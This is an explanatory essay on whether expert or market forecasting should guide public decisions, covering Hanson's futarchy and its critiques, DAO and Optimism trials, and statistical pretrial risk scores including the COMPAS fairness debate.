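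Landa and Pevnick reply that the model leaves out much of what makes politics hard. The people in it agree on what the problem is and recognise a better solution once someone suggests it, so bad ideas do no harm. Legislators have to decide which problems to solve while disagreeing about what would count as an improvement. The model fits some public tasks well. Residents, drivers and engineers who want the quickest bus route across a town may find a better one together than the engineers would alone. The model is much less useful if the residents would rather spend the money on a clinic. Jeffrey argues that the value of varied knowledge supports expert institutions, because they can bring together people from many disciplines.

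Since 2025, the debate has turned to whether doubts about informed voters apply equally to everyone else. Young people, for example, might be better judges of climate policy because they have a greater stake in the distant future, but they may also have less experience. On this argument, nobody can say in advance that giving more votes to young people, or to graduates, would improve decisions. The same is true of bringing an expert body under closer democratic control. Equal votes can still be defended as a matter of justice, but on this argument many democratic reforms, like epistocratic ones, can't be defended by claiming that they would produce wiser choices.

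The economist Garett Jones argues in *10% Less Democracy* (2020) that countries with independent central banks have had lower inflation and steadier growth than those whose politicians control monetary policy more closely. This is some of the best evidence that shielding experts from voters can work. The evidence concerns a task whose results anyone can measure, and in most countries the law sets the bank's goals. A low inflation rate shows that the bank is good at controlling inflation, but not how many jobs a country should be willing to lose to keep inflation low.

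## Futarchy: voters set the goals, betting markets choose the policies

The economist Robin Hanson would extend the central-bank model to most of government, with betting markets in place of the bank. Under his proposed system, futarchy, elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and a policy would become law when people betting on that measure clearly expected the policy to raise it. Futarchy is an unusually clear attempt to base authority over factual questions on predictive accuracy while leaving value questions to the public.

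### How a bill would become law

Countries often adopt harmful policies that well-informed people warned against at the time. In *Futarchy*, Hanson argues that putting those people in charge would not help much, because they might serve themselves and would soon stop being the best informed. A betting market doesn't require anyone to pick the experts. People who know something that the price does not yet reflect can profit by trading on it, and people who only think they do lose money and eventually stop. Hanson's evidence is that racetrack odds predict better than racing experts and that trading in orange juice futures has improved on official weather forecasts. Markets don't always give the best forecasts, as Good Judgment's comparison with Polymarket on the 2026 Senate races showed, but Hanson's argument only requires them to do better than legislatures.

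The procedure has four steps:

1. The legislature defines a measure of national welfare. It might start from GDP and add health, leisure, inequality, happiness and the environment.
2. When someone proposes a policy, two markets open. Traders in one bet on future welfare if the policy is adopted, and traders in the other bet on it if the policy is not.
3. If the first price is clearly higher than the second, the policy becomes law.
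4. Traders on the path not taken get their money back. The other bets pay out once officials have measured welfare.

The programmer Vitalik Buterin (2014) gives the example of a bank bailout in *An Introduction to Futarchy*. The government judges the policy by GDP ten years later, and each token pays $1 per trillion dollars of that GDP. Over two weeks of trading, the "bailout" token averages $24.94 and the "no bailout" token $26.20. Traders therefore expect GDP to be $1.26 trillion lower with a bailout, so the government does not bail out the banks.

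Everyone who traded the "bailout" token then gets a refund. Someone who bought a "no bailout" token at $26.20 gains 80 cents if GDP turns out to be $27 trillion and loses $1.20 if it is $25 trillion. Another trader, sure that a bailout would lift GDP to $28 trillion, might have bought "bailout" tokens at $24.94 and pushed up their price. After the refund, that trader has neither gained nor lost money, and nobody finds out whether the forecast was right. Futarchy therefore builds up a forecasting record only for the options that governments choose.

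A rich bank could try to buy its bailout by bidding up the first token. Hanson answers that anyone can profit by trading against a false price, so a manipulator mostly ends up paying better-informed people to correct it. The rule also uses the average price over the whole trading period, which gives those people time to respond. Buterin reports a reply from the critic Paul Hewitt, who thinks traders may mistake a sudden price jump for news and buy too. Hanson's defence works when traders with plenty of money are ready to bet against the manipulator, which is more likely for a bank bailout than for a change to fishing quotas.

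Futarchy also has trouble judging policies with small effects. Buterin imagines an analyst who expects a company's shares to be worth $7.20 in a year, give or take $2.50, and who thinks the chief executive accounts for only 8 cents of this. The market prices are $7.70 if the executive stays and $7.40 if he goes, so traders seem to value him at 30 cents. The analyst thinks this is far too much but can't safely bet that the gap is too wide. The executive will probably stay, in which case the "goes" half of the bet is refunded and the analyst is left with a large bet against the whole company. Buterin concludes that futarchy suits big decisions much better than fine adjustments.

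Hewitt also doubts that anyone can forecast national welfare twenty years ahead, an objection Hanson quotes at length in *Hewitt on Futarchy*. Hanson has since answered a similar complaint from the writer Sunil Suri in *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*. He argues that if we judge policies by their long-term results, every system of government has to estimate those results, and there is no reason to expect betting markets to do it worse. The comparison is fair, but futarchy makes the forecast binding, so a legislature could not set aside a twenty-year forecast it distrusted, as it can now.

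### Christiano's division of labour

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano proposes a similar division of labor without betting markets. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he has citizens choose society's aims and legislators devise the means. He thinks ordinary people are competent to choose the aims, but that devising the means takes so much social science that they could master it only by giving up their other work. In *Values-Only Voting?* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2017), Jason Brennan, who defends epistocracy, compares the arrangement to a yacht whose owner can't sail but names the destination and can dismiss the captain.

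The arrangement depends on experts and politicians pursuing the aims that citizens chose rather than their own. In a 2012 article, *Rational Deliberation among Experts and Citizens*, Christiano relies partly on rivalry among experts to ensure this. Parties, unions and other associations have their own experts, who sympathise with different groups of citizens and have reason to expose one another's mistakes. He also relies on overlapping knowledge. A voter who cannot follow an economist's model may be able to follow a union official, who can follow a policy adviser, who can follow the economist. Agreement among experts also limits what politicians can propose, because a policy that economists of every serious school expect to fail is hard to defend in public.

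Brennan doubts that this is enough. A yacht owner can see whether the boat has reached Bermuda or Haiti. But suppose voters elect a Full Employment Party and unemployment doubles in four years. To know whether to blame the party or a recession, they would need the social science that Christiano says they lack. Rivalry among experts helps only if voters can tell which experts to believe.

Futarchy has a better answer to this problem. Nobody has to assess a trader's economics, because traders who misjudge the effects of policies lose money whether or not voters understand why. Futarchy also avoids Viehoff's objection that citizens cannot agree on which expert to follow, since they need to agree only on the rule. It does not commit the expert/boss fallacy either, because it does not treat accuracy as the source of anyone's right to rule. The legislature delegates power to the traders because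 of their accuracy, does so for a stated purpose, and can take the power back.

Votes on values would count equally, but traders would have very unequal power over the choice of policy. A nurse who knows that a hospital plan will fail but can stake only £200 will move the price less than a fund with £2 million and a worse forecast. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson concedes that elites would have disproportionate influence in the markets but sees no reason to expect it to exceed what they already have through lobbying, think tanks and the media.

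Brennan also questions whether citizens are better at choosing aims than at choosing means, since the biases and lack of incentive that make people careless about facts apply to values too. Hanson does not claim to fix this. In an interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking, he says that democracy has one system for combining people's values and another for combining their information, and that he wants to replace only the system for combining information.

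### A value choice inside the measure

Whether Hanson can change how policies are chosen without changing how goals are set depends on how much the measure of welfare has to settle. Suppose every forecaster correctly predicts that policy A will yield 20 units of welfare now and policy B will yield 100 units in fifty years. To compare the policies, the measure needs a discount rate, which reduces the weight of a benefit for each year people wait for it. At a rate of *r*, a benefit due in fifty years is divided by (1 + *r*)⁵⁰.

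| Discount rate | Value of A | Value of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 100 | B |
| 1% | 20 | 61 | B |
| 3.3% | 20 | 20 | Tie |
| 5% | 20 | 9 | A |

Raising the discount rate from 1% to 5% reverses the decision even though no forecast has changed. The only difference is that people alive now are expected to give up less for people fifty years from now.

When the units are money, part of the discount rate is a matter of fact. Economists often calculate the rate as *δ* + *ηg*, where *g* is the expected growth of income per head, *η* is how fast extra money loses its value as people get richer, and *δ* is how much less a benefit counts merely because it comes later. In his 2006 review of climate change for the British government, Nicholas Stern used 0.1% + 1 × 1.3%, or 1.4%. William Nordhaus, who favoured slower cuts in emissions, preferred figures closer to 1.5% + 2 × 2%, or 5.5%.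 Traders could bet on *g*, but their bets could not settle *δ* or the part of *η* that expresses how much a gain to the rich should count compared with a gain to the poor.

The date on which bets pay out has a similar effect. Buterin's tokens depend on GDP in the tenth year, so they would give policy B no credit, as if the discount rate after ten years were infinite. A measure covering a century would credit B, but traders would have to wait most of a lifetime for their money unless they could sell their bets earlier.

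A defender of futarchy can accept all this, since the discount rate is a value question and the legislature answers value questions. Writing the rate into law would at least make it visible, an improvement on budgets that don't state how much weight the future gets. But few voters have a view on whether the rate should be 1% or 5%, so somebody has to translate "we should care about our grandchildren" into a number. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) raises this worry about online organisations that use futarchy, where a handful of people may settle the values built into a market even if the members approve it in a routine vote. Health agencies face the same problem when they decide what a year of life is worth.

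Most people would want to know which policies a 1% discount rate would lead to before agreeing to it. If the list included a carbon tax that doubled their heating bills, some would ask for a higher rate. They would then be choosing their values partly by looking at the policies, which voters under futarchy are not supposed to do.

### Learning what to want

The economist Tyler Cowen, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, has said he would bet against futarchy because values and beliefs do not separate so easily. Brennan makes a related point about Christiano's scheme. Parties campaign on aims such as protecting the environment or raising growth, and voters cannot sensibly choose between these without knowing how much of one the country must give up to get more of the other. So voters would still need some of the knowledge the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary for them.

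A deeper version of the argument holds that people discover their aims by weighing means. The American philosopher John Dewey defended this view in *Theory of Valuation* (1939), using a comic story by Charles Lamb. In the story, villagers discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and afterwards they burn down a house whenever they want pork. They correctly predict that the fire will roast the pork, but they wrongly treat the value of the meal as fixed, without considering what they destroy to get it.

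Suppose a country votes to give road deaths a heavy weight in its measure of welfare. Traders correctly predict that tracking every car and fining every driver who speeds would save 1,000 lives a year. If an ordinary legislature debated a bill to do this, many citizens would realise for the first time how much they mind the state knowing where they drive. They hadn't needed to think about this when they voted on the measure, because nobody had proposed the tracking yet. Under futarchy, the bill would pass unless the measure already gave weight to privacy.

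The traders cannot correct the omission. A trader who hates surveillance still makes money by betting that the bill will raise measured welfare, because the payout depends on the measure. The more accurate the traders are, the more reliably they will find policies that raise the measure by sacrificing whatever it leaves out. In Buterin's extreme example, the measure is GDP per head and the winning policy is to kill everyone except the super-rich. A legislature would obviously stop that, but he adds that if legislatures often have to reverse such results, futarchy becomes ordinary democracy again. He also notes that lobbyists who now push for a policy could push instead for an addition to the measure that happens to favour it.

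Hanson replies on Overcoming Bias that anyone who wants to act consistently must combine all their values into a single scale, so the critics' objection applies to any consistent system of government. He also argues that futarchy is not unusual in giving people a number to game, since politicians already try to maximise votes and game that number too. When Cowen told the *Telegraph* that governing is too complex to leave to predictions, Hanson replied in *Cowen Disses Futarchy* that people could say the same of elections, courts or any other institution.

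The point about consistency proves less than Hanson needs. In standard decision theory, a person with consistent preferences chooses *as if* maximising a single score. That does not mean the person could write the score down beforehand, as futarchy requires the legislature to do. A legislature may not even have a consistent scale, since Arrow proved that no voting rule can meet a few modest conditions and always turn people's rankings into a coherent collective one. Hanson's comparison with votes is stronger, but a vote is a much less specific target than an index. A voter who dislikes being tracked can punish the government for it at the next election, even if nobody listed privacy among the country's aims.

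Hanson's most direct answer is a veto built into the design. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson 2013) works through thirty problems with futarchy before settling on a specific version. One of the safeguards in that version is a veto on policies that traders expect to seriously harm welfare *as later legislatures will define it*. If people are going to discover that they hate being tracked and add privacy to the measure, traders who foresee this can block the bill now. The veto would catch some of the worst omissions, but it makes today's law depend on a forecast of future values, and it only works if people would come to object. They may instead get used to being tracked and never give privacy a weight. The traders would then be right to let the bill through, but whether the country ought to have come to accept tracking would still be an open question.

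### What a conditional price measures

Futarchy also faces a technical objection, which applies even if everyone agrees on how to measure welfare. A conditional price estimates how high welfare will be in the cases where a government adopts a policy, but to decide, the government needs to know what difference adopting the policy would make. For example, people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But as the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight points out in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, people with high levels are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin helps only a little.

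Imagine that a country is equally likely to have a good decade or a bad one. Welfare will be 100 in a good decade and 80 in a bad one, and a stimulus package would add 5 in either case. Officials see trouble coming before traders do. They adopt the package in 80% of the bad cases and 20% of the good ones, and traders know this. The two prices should then be:

- with the stimulus, 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 105 = 89
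- without it, 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 100 = 96

The stimulus package seems to lower welfare by 7, although it always raises it by 5. The forecasts are still correct, because over many decades welfare would average 89 with a stimulus and 96 without one, and anyone who bet otherwise would lose money. Traders could therefore predict what happens after each decision as accurately as possible and still give a government bad advice about which decision to make.

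Hanson has known about this problem since 1999 and calls it decision selection bias. In *Decision Selection Bias*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that it arises only when decision-makers use information that prices don't include. In the stimulus example, it arose because officials knew something that traders didn't. The remedy is to base the decision on prices alone, or to let officials trade so that prices reflect what they know. He thinks serious distortions would be rare.

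Dynomight replies that putting the market in charge doesn't solve the problem if traders expect to learn more before trading ends. Suppose traders are choosing which of two coins to flip, and want heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. When trading ends, the coin with the higher price is flipped. Its tokens pay $1 if it lands heads, and everyone who bet on the other coin gets a refund. Given what traders know at the start, A is the better choice.

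But a trader who expects to learn the truth about B before the market closes should be willing to pay 80 cents for a B token. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organisers will flip it, and the trader will make 20 cents. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organisers will flip A, and the trader will get the 80 cents back. B therefore trades far above A, even though everyone thinks A is more likely to land heads. When Bolton Bailey ran this as a real experiment, traders did behave this way, though prices became accurate at the end, after he revealed the truth about coin B.

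Dynomight also proves that no change to the payouts can fully fix this, as long as bets are cancelled whenever the price is too low. A trader's winnings depend only on what happens in cases where the bet isn't cancelled. Two traders who agree about those cases will value a token equally, even if they disagree completely about what would have happened in the other cases, so the price cannot reflect their beliefs about the other cases.

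Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that prices in both the experiment and a harder variant would be badly biased. He attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set the price but before anyone decides. He advises deciding immediately after measuring the price. If the right time for a decision is uncertain, traders can repeatedly choose between coin A, coin B and waiting. An online organisation could do this easily because software can carry out a decision within seconds. A government would find it harder, because ministers learn things all the time and a crisis may force them to act before or after the announced date. Letting officials trade on what they know would also give them a financial reason to keep it secret until they had placed their bets.

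The other repair is to leave some decisions to chance, which breaks the link between a policy and the circumstances that usually lead to it. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) starts from the finding that always choosing the option with the best forecast does not always reward honest forecasts. Traders do best by forecasting honestly if every option has some chance of being chosen and bets on options less likely to be chosen pay proportionally more. If an option has a 1 in 20 chance, multiplying its payouts by 20 gives traders the same expected reward as an ordinary prediction market. But a government using this method must sometimes adopt a policy that it has good reason to think is worse. That would be acceptable for a charity choosing between leaflets but not for a country deciding whether to bail out its banks.

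Hanson suggests a more limited version, in which a government would randomly reject about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise pass. He thinks this would make the "not adopted" price reliable, though the "adopted" price might still be biased. A reader of his blog asked whether the bets would have to cover only the random rejections, and simple arithmetic supports the worry. If 50 of every 100 proposals would otherwise pass, the rule would randomly reject two or three of them, while another 50 would fail in the usual way, so the "not adopted" price would mostly reflect those 50.

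Dynomight concludes that governments should treat conditional markets like other observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to weigh. Futarchy would then advise governments rather than choose their policies. Hanson has also proposed advisory markets as a first step, but an official who weighs the price against other evidence is again using information that traders may lack.

### Trials with real decisions

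No national government has adopted futarchy. Most of the organisations that have tried it are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which hold money in common and make decisions through software and digital tokens. A DAO can use the price of its own token as the measure of welfare. Most holders want that price to rise, so they have much less to disagree about than the citizens of a country do.

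The main platform is MetaDAO, which launched in November 2023. Galaxy, an investment firm that deals in digital assets, counted 62 decisions across nine DAOs in an early report, *The State of Onchain Futarchy*. One of those DAOs, Sanctum, attracted 1,648 participants to its first four decisions, although some may have come in the hope of free tokens. Trading on proposals rose from $205,000 in the third quarter of 2025 to $3.6 million in the fourth, and the number of projects launched on the platform rose from two to eight, according to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*. By October 2026, decision markets on all platforms governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs, according to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, which is less than many town councils spend in a year.

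These organisations have had to decide what Hanson's "clearly" means. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* mentions a margin of 3% between the two average prices. It also says that traders can't help with decisions too small to affect the token, such as whether an imaginary InflationDAO should change its mascot. MetaDAO doesn't leave everything to the market either. According to Blockworks' account of its governance, any three of six key-holders can remove or cancel a proposal, a power meant for cases where a proposal or team cannot otherwise proceed.

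A 2025 test by Optimism, a group of linked blockchain networks, was more informative because it compared futarchy with a committee. Each chose five of the same 22 projects for grants of 100,000 OP, Optimism's own token. The aim was to increase, over 84 days, the money users had deposited in each project across the networks. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 people made 5,898 trades with play money, after the organisers had removed 4,122 suspected bots.

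The traders and the committee each chose five projects, two of which were the same. Deposits in the traders' five grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the committee's, mostly because of one project, Balancer & Beets, which the committee had ranked sixth, one point short of a grant. The traders also picked the worst performer of all the projects chosen. Someone on the committee's side complained that the committee had seen little more than names on a spreadsheet. Optimism answered that the committee had been free to run its usual process. Because the two sides differed on only three projects each, the result shows at most that the traders did no worse.

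The traders predicted that deposits in their five projects would grow by about $239 million in total, but they grew by only about $31 million. Play money may explain some of the error, since nobody lost anything by being too hopeful, and people connected with a project could bid up its forecast to help it win a grant. The traders' favourite, Rocket Pool, was forecast to gain $59 million but gained nothing. People seem to have been confused about whether the measure counted deposits in Rocket Pool itself or the use of its token elsewhere, so the forecast partly depended on a misunderstanding of the goal.

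Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* then tested whether the grants caused growth. The fifth and sixth projects had almost identical forecasts, but only the fifth received a grant, so the analysts could compare projects just above and below the cutoff. The grants seemed to help at first, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysts accounted for each project's earlier growth. With so few projects, they could not rule out an effect. The way projects were selected may have contributed to this result. Traders forecast how much each project would grow *if* it received a grant, and the organisers ranked projects by that forecast without subtracting how much each would have grown without one. A project that would have thrived anyway could therefore rank above a struggling one that a grant would have saved.

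## Risk scores in bail decisions

A pretrial risk score is a forecast about one person. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial, and on what terms. The judge may accept a promise to return or set a sum of money as bail. *Psychological AI* points out that setting bail often means jail for people too poor to pay. No court has yet found the defendant guilty, so the usual grounds for detention are predictions that the defendant will miss court or commit a crime before the trial. Bail is a favourable case for the argument from accuracy because forecasting is already part of the judge's job.

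The Public Safety Assessment, which courts in many states use, relies on nine facts about the defendant's age, current charge and record. Court staff add up points to get two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, plus a warning flag for violence. Local officials draw up a table that converts the scores into a recommendation, such as release with a monthly phone call, and the judge can ignore it. COMPAS, a commercial tool, can draw on 137 items, some from a questionnaire, and its owner keeps the formula secret.

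### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts, who weigh the facts about a person informally, with formulas that combine the same facts in the same way every time. One of his examples was a 1928 study of parole in Illinois by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who counted how many of 21 factors, such as work history and type of offence, were in a prisoner's favour. As Recht (2025) recounts in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists left many cases undecided and were much worse than Burgess's count at predicting who would fail on parole.

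Grove and Meehl (1996) gathered 136 comparisons of predictions by experts and formulas in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. The studies covered medical diagnosis, success at work, parole and many other subjects. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 of them, the expert was clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the other 64. Most of the experts had information that the formula lacked, and experience made almost no difference to their accuracy.

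The evidence on crime is less one-sided. According to *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018), the three studies of reoffending in this collection that tracked accuracy found people and formulas about equally accurate. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid in which 400 people recruited online each read short descriptions of 50 real defendants and predicted whether they would reoffend. They were right 62% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS. But they learned after every answer whether they had been right, which judges seldom do. In the paper's own repeat of the experiment, without that feedback, the algorithms did clearly better.

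Recht offers a simple explanation for Meehl's result. Suppose 30% of defendants with the same recorded facts miss court. The best-scoring forecast for each of them is then 30%, and a formula built from past cases will come close to that figure as long as the future resembles the past. An expert can beat the 30% forecast only by noticing something the records leave out. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. He granted that experts sometimes notice such facts, but he insisted on checking how often they are right when they overrule the formula.

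Recht objects that agreeing to judge everyone by averages nearly guarantees that the formula will win, and that judges and doctors often consider benefits the measure ignores. These are fair limits on what the evidence shows, but improving an average still helps individual people, as it would if a formula allowed a court to jail fifty fewer defendants with no increase in missed hearings.

### The outcomes nobody observes

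The best-known evidence on bail comes from New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on hundreds of thousands of cases and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release. The city could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% while jailing people at the same rate as the judges did, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. Violent crime also fell in the simulation, and the algorithm could have achieved these gains while reducing racial disparities.

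Futarchy's markets build up a record only for the policies that governments adopt, and bail has the same problem. If a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. The algorithm might recommend releasing him because he resembles people who behaved well, but the judge may have seen something in court that set him apart, such as a threat to a witness.

To get around this, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, while a stricter one releases 80 of a similar 100. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90 and have the algorithm choose ten of them to jail. They then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the stricter judge released. Because everyone in both groups was actually released, the researchers know how they all behaved.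 If fewer of the algorithm's 80 get into trouble, it has chosen better than the stricter judge.

The direct comparison with stricter judges can only test an algorithm that jails additional people. The main figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm could also release people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers estimated how those people would have behaved from similar defendants who went free. These estimates could be too optimistic, though the direct comparison also favoured the algorithm.

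The main analysis also uses "crime" to mean failure to appear in court, because state law at the time required New York's judges to consider only whether a defendant would return. A city could use the better predictions to reduce missed hearings by up to 24.7% or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. It could also reduce both by smaller amounts, but it couldn't get both full reductions together. The algorithm can estimate this trade-off, but it can't determine which balance the city ought to choose.

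### Where to draw the line

To turn a probability into a decision, a court needs to compare two mistakes. Let *W* be the cost of detaining someone who would not have offended and *L* the cost of releasing someone who does. If a defendant has a probability *p* of offending, releasing him has an expected cost of *pL* and detaining him an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*. The costs are equal when *pL* = (1 − *p*)*W*, which gives a threshold of

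*p* = *W*/(*W* + *L*)

A court that wants to minimise the expected cost should detain people above this threshold and release those below it.

| Cost of a needless detention | Threshold | Defendant with a 30% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Four times the cost of a wrong release (*W* = 4*L*) | 0.8 | Release |
| The same (*W* = *L*) | 0.5 | Release |
| A quarter of it (*W* = *L*/4) | 0.2 | Detain |

Courts that agree a defendant has a 30% risk of offending can still disagree about whether to jail him, because they may set different risk thresholds for detention. A court with a 20% threshold is willing to jail four people who would not have offended to stop one who would have. With an 80% threshold, it would rather let four people offend than jail one who would not have.

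Research can help estimate these harms. The economists Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang found in 2018 that pretrial detention made defendants more likely to plead guilty and less likely to hold a formal job later, so *W* includes more than time in jail. *L* depends on what the score predicts. If a missed hearing is only a tenth as bad as a needless detention, the threshold for jailing someone to prevent a missed hearing is about 91%. It therefore makes little sense to set a single threshold for "pretrial failure", which combines missed hearings and assaults.

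The formula also assigns no harm to jailing someone who *would* have offended. But that person has not yet done anything, and jail is just as unpleasant for him. If his detention counts as much as anyone else's, the court should detain only when *pL* is greater than *W*, so the threshold becomes *W*/*L*. When *W* is a quarter of *L*, the threshold rises from 20% to 25%, and when the two are equal, no risk below 100% is high enough. A court cannot use a forecast to decide which formula to apply.

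*Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025) points out that critics who reject formal decision theory usually still call decisions good or bad, but are less clear about their standard. Similarly, a judge who jails a defendant at a 30% risk is acting as if a needless detention were less than 43% as bad as a wrong release, even if she has never thought about it. Writing the figure down at least lets other people object to it, though some would rather not put numbers on such judgments.

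### Can the statistician just report a number?

Philosophers of science call this the argument from inductive risk. In a 1953 paper, Richard Rudner observed that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis. Scientists therefore have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. They should want more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner concluded that scientists have to make value judgements as part of their work. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) applies the same idea to algorithms that screen loan applicants or flag students for cheating. Whoever runs such a system has to choose a cut-off, which the paper treats as an ethical choice.

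Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of probability, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. A laboratory testing a vaccine may not know whether it is for children or animals, so it can't choose one standard of proof that suits both. On this view, the risk score given to the judge should be a probability, such as 30%, and the judge or the legislature should supply *W* and *L*.

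Rudner had anticipated the reply. Someone who reports a probability of 30% has already accepted the claim that it is 30% rather than 20% or 40%. Since 2000, the philosopher Heather Douglas has extended his argument to earlier stages of research. In one of her examples, pathologists disagreed about which liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin showed tumours. A pathologist worried about missing a cause of cancer might classify borderline slides as showing tumours, which would raise the estimated risk before anyone reported it. The argument also applies to scientists who advise governments in an emergency.

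The designers of a risk score also have to settle borderline questions, such as whether a hearing counts as missed if the defendant turns up the next morning, and how far back to look for old convictions. Richard Jeffrey's division of labour can't remove these choices, but it is still good advice about the largest one, which is where to set the cut-off. A judge can set it herself if she is told that "30 in 100 people like this missed court", but if she is told only "high risk", someone has already partly chosen it for her. With the Public Safety Assessment, local officials make much of this choice when they draw up the accompanying table, which few voters have ever seen.

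### COMPAS and two meanings of fairness

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not arrested again in the next two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again.

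Both sides had their figures right. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan soon proved that a score generally can't be fair in both senses when the groups have different base rates, meaning different overall rates of rearrest. In the Broward data, these were about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. A larger gap makes the reason easier to see:

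| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would be rearrested | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, and would be rearrested | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged, but would not be | 200 | 80 |
| **Share of flagged people who would be rearrested** | 60% | 60% |
| **Share of would-be rearrests that the score catches** | 60% | 60% |
| **Share of harmless people flagged** | 200 of 500 = 40% | 80 of 800 = 10% |

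The score has the same precision in both groups, since 60% of the people it flags in each are later rearrested. It also catches the same share of future rearrests. Yet among people who are not rearrested, members of group A are four times as likely to be flagged. Group A has more correct flags, so at the same precision it must also have more mistaken ones. It also has fewer people who are not rearrested, so a larger share of them are flagged.

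In general, suppose a share *b* of a group would be rearrested, the score catches a share *c* of them, and a share *v* of the people it flags would be rearrested. Out of everyone in the group, the score correctly flags *bc*. For every *v* correct flags there are 1 − *v* mistaken ones, so the mistaken flags come to *bc*(1 − *v*)/*v*. Dividing by the harmless share of the group, 1 − *b*, gives

share of harmless people flagged = *c* × *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*

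If *c* and *v* are the same in both groups but *b* is not, the share of flags that are correct must differ between the groups, unless the score makes no mistaken flags or catches nobody. Suppose a new version of the score flagged only 10% of the harmless people in group A and still caught 300 of the others. About 86% of its flags would then be correct in group A, compared with 60% in group B, so the score would no longer treat the groups equally in Northpointe's sense.

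Better forecasts would shrink the problem, since a perfect score would produce no mistakes in either group. With imperfect scores, a court has to choose between one threshold for everyone and a separate threshold for each group. A strong argument for a single threshold is that it follows from giving *W* and *L* the same values for every defendant. But harmless people in group A, which has more rearrests, then bear more of the needless detention. The court could even this out by raising the threshold for A, but it would then release some people in A who were riskier than people it jailed in B.

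The base rates themselves may be unfair. COMPAS's accuracy is measured by how well it predicts arrests, and police arrest more people in the places they patrol most. Even if the police recorded every crime equally well, a group's high crime rate might result from past mistreatment. To test for this, *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) asks whether a piece of evidence would still predict the outcome in a similar society without the injustice. In the paper's example, a system that sends police to districts with a history of crime fails the test to the extent that segregation and lack of investment caused crime to cluster there. Evenly spaced cameras that detect crimes in progress pass it.

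In a bail hearing, a defendant's postcode would probably fail the test, while a message about plans to leave the country would pass. Loi and colleagues don't want to forbid evidence that fails, but they ask for more caution when the state uses it to punish or restrain people than when it uses it to help them. On their view, the same prediction may therefore be accurate enough to justify offering a defendant a lift to court but not to justify locking him up.

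### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make the most sweeping attack on such systems in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They use the term "predictive optimisation" for systems in which machine learning predicts a person's future and someone uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. They list seven flaws and find at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight systems they examine, which include a hiring tool, a tool for detecting child abuse and COMPAS.

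A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A risk score can identify people who are likely to miss court without showing why they would miss it. Some forget the date or can't get time off work. In a New York study of people summoned for minor offences, Alissa Fishbane, Aurélie Ouss and Anuj Shah found that text-message reminders reduced missed court dates by up to 21%. Sorting people only into "release" and "detain" would never reveal this. Detention and high bail can also change the behaviour a score is meant to predict, for example by making people more likely to reoffend later.

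Another flaw is that developers train a tool on one population and courts use it on another. Wang and colleagues report that in some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, the rate of violent reoffending was less than a tenth of the rate in the tool's training data. The same score then stands for a much lower risk than its designers intended, so courts detain too many people. Wang and colleagues also cite Dressel and Farid's finding that a simple model with two pieces of information predicted almost as well as COMPAS, which uses many more. This suggests that better software may not make reoffending much more predictable.

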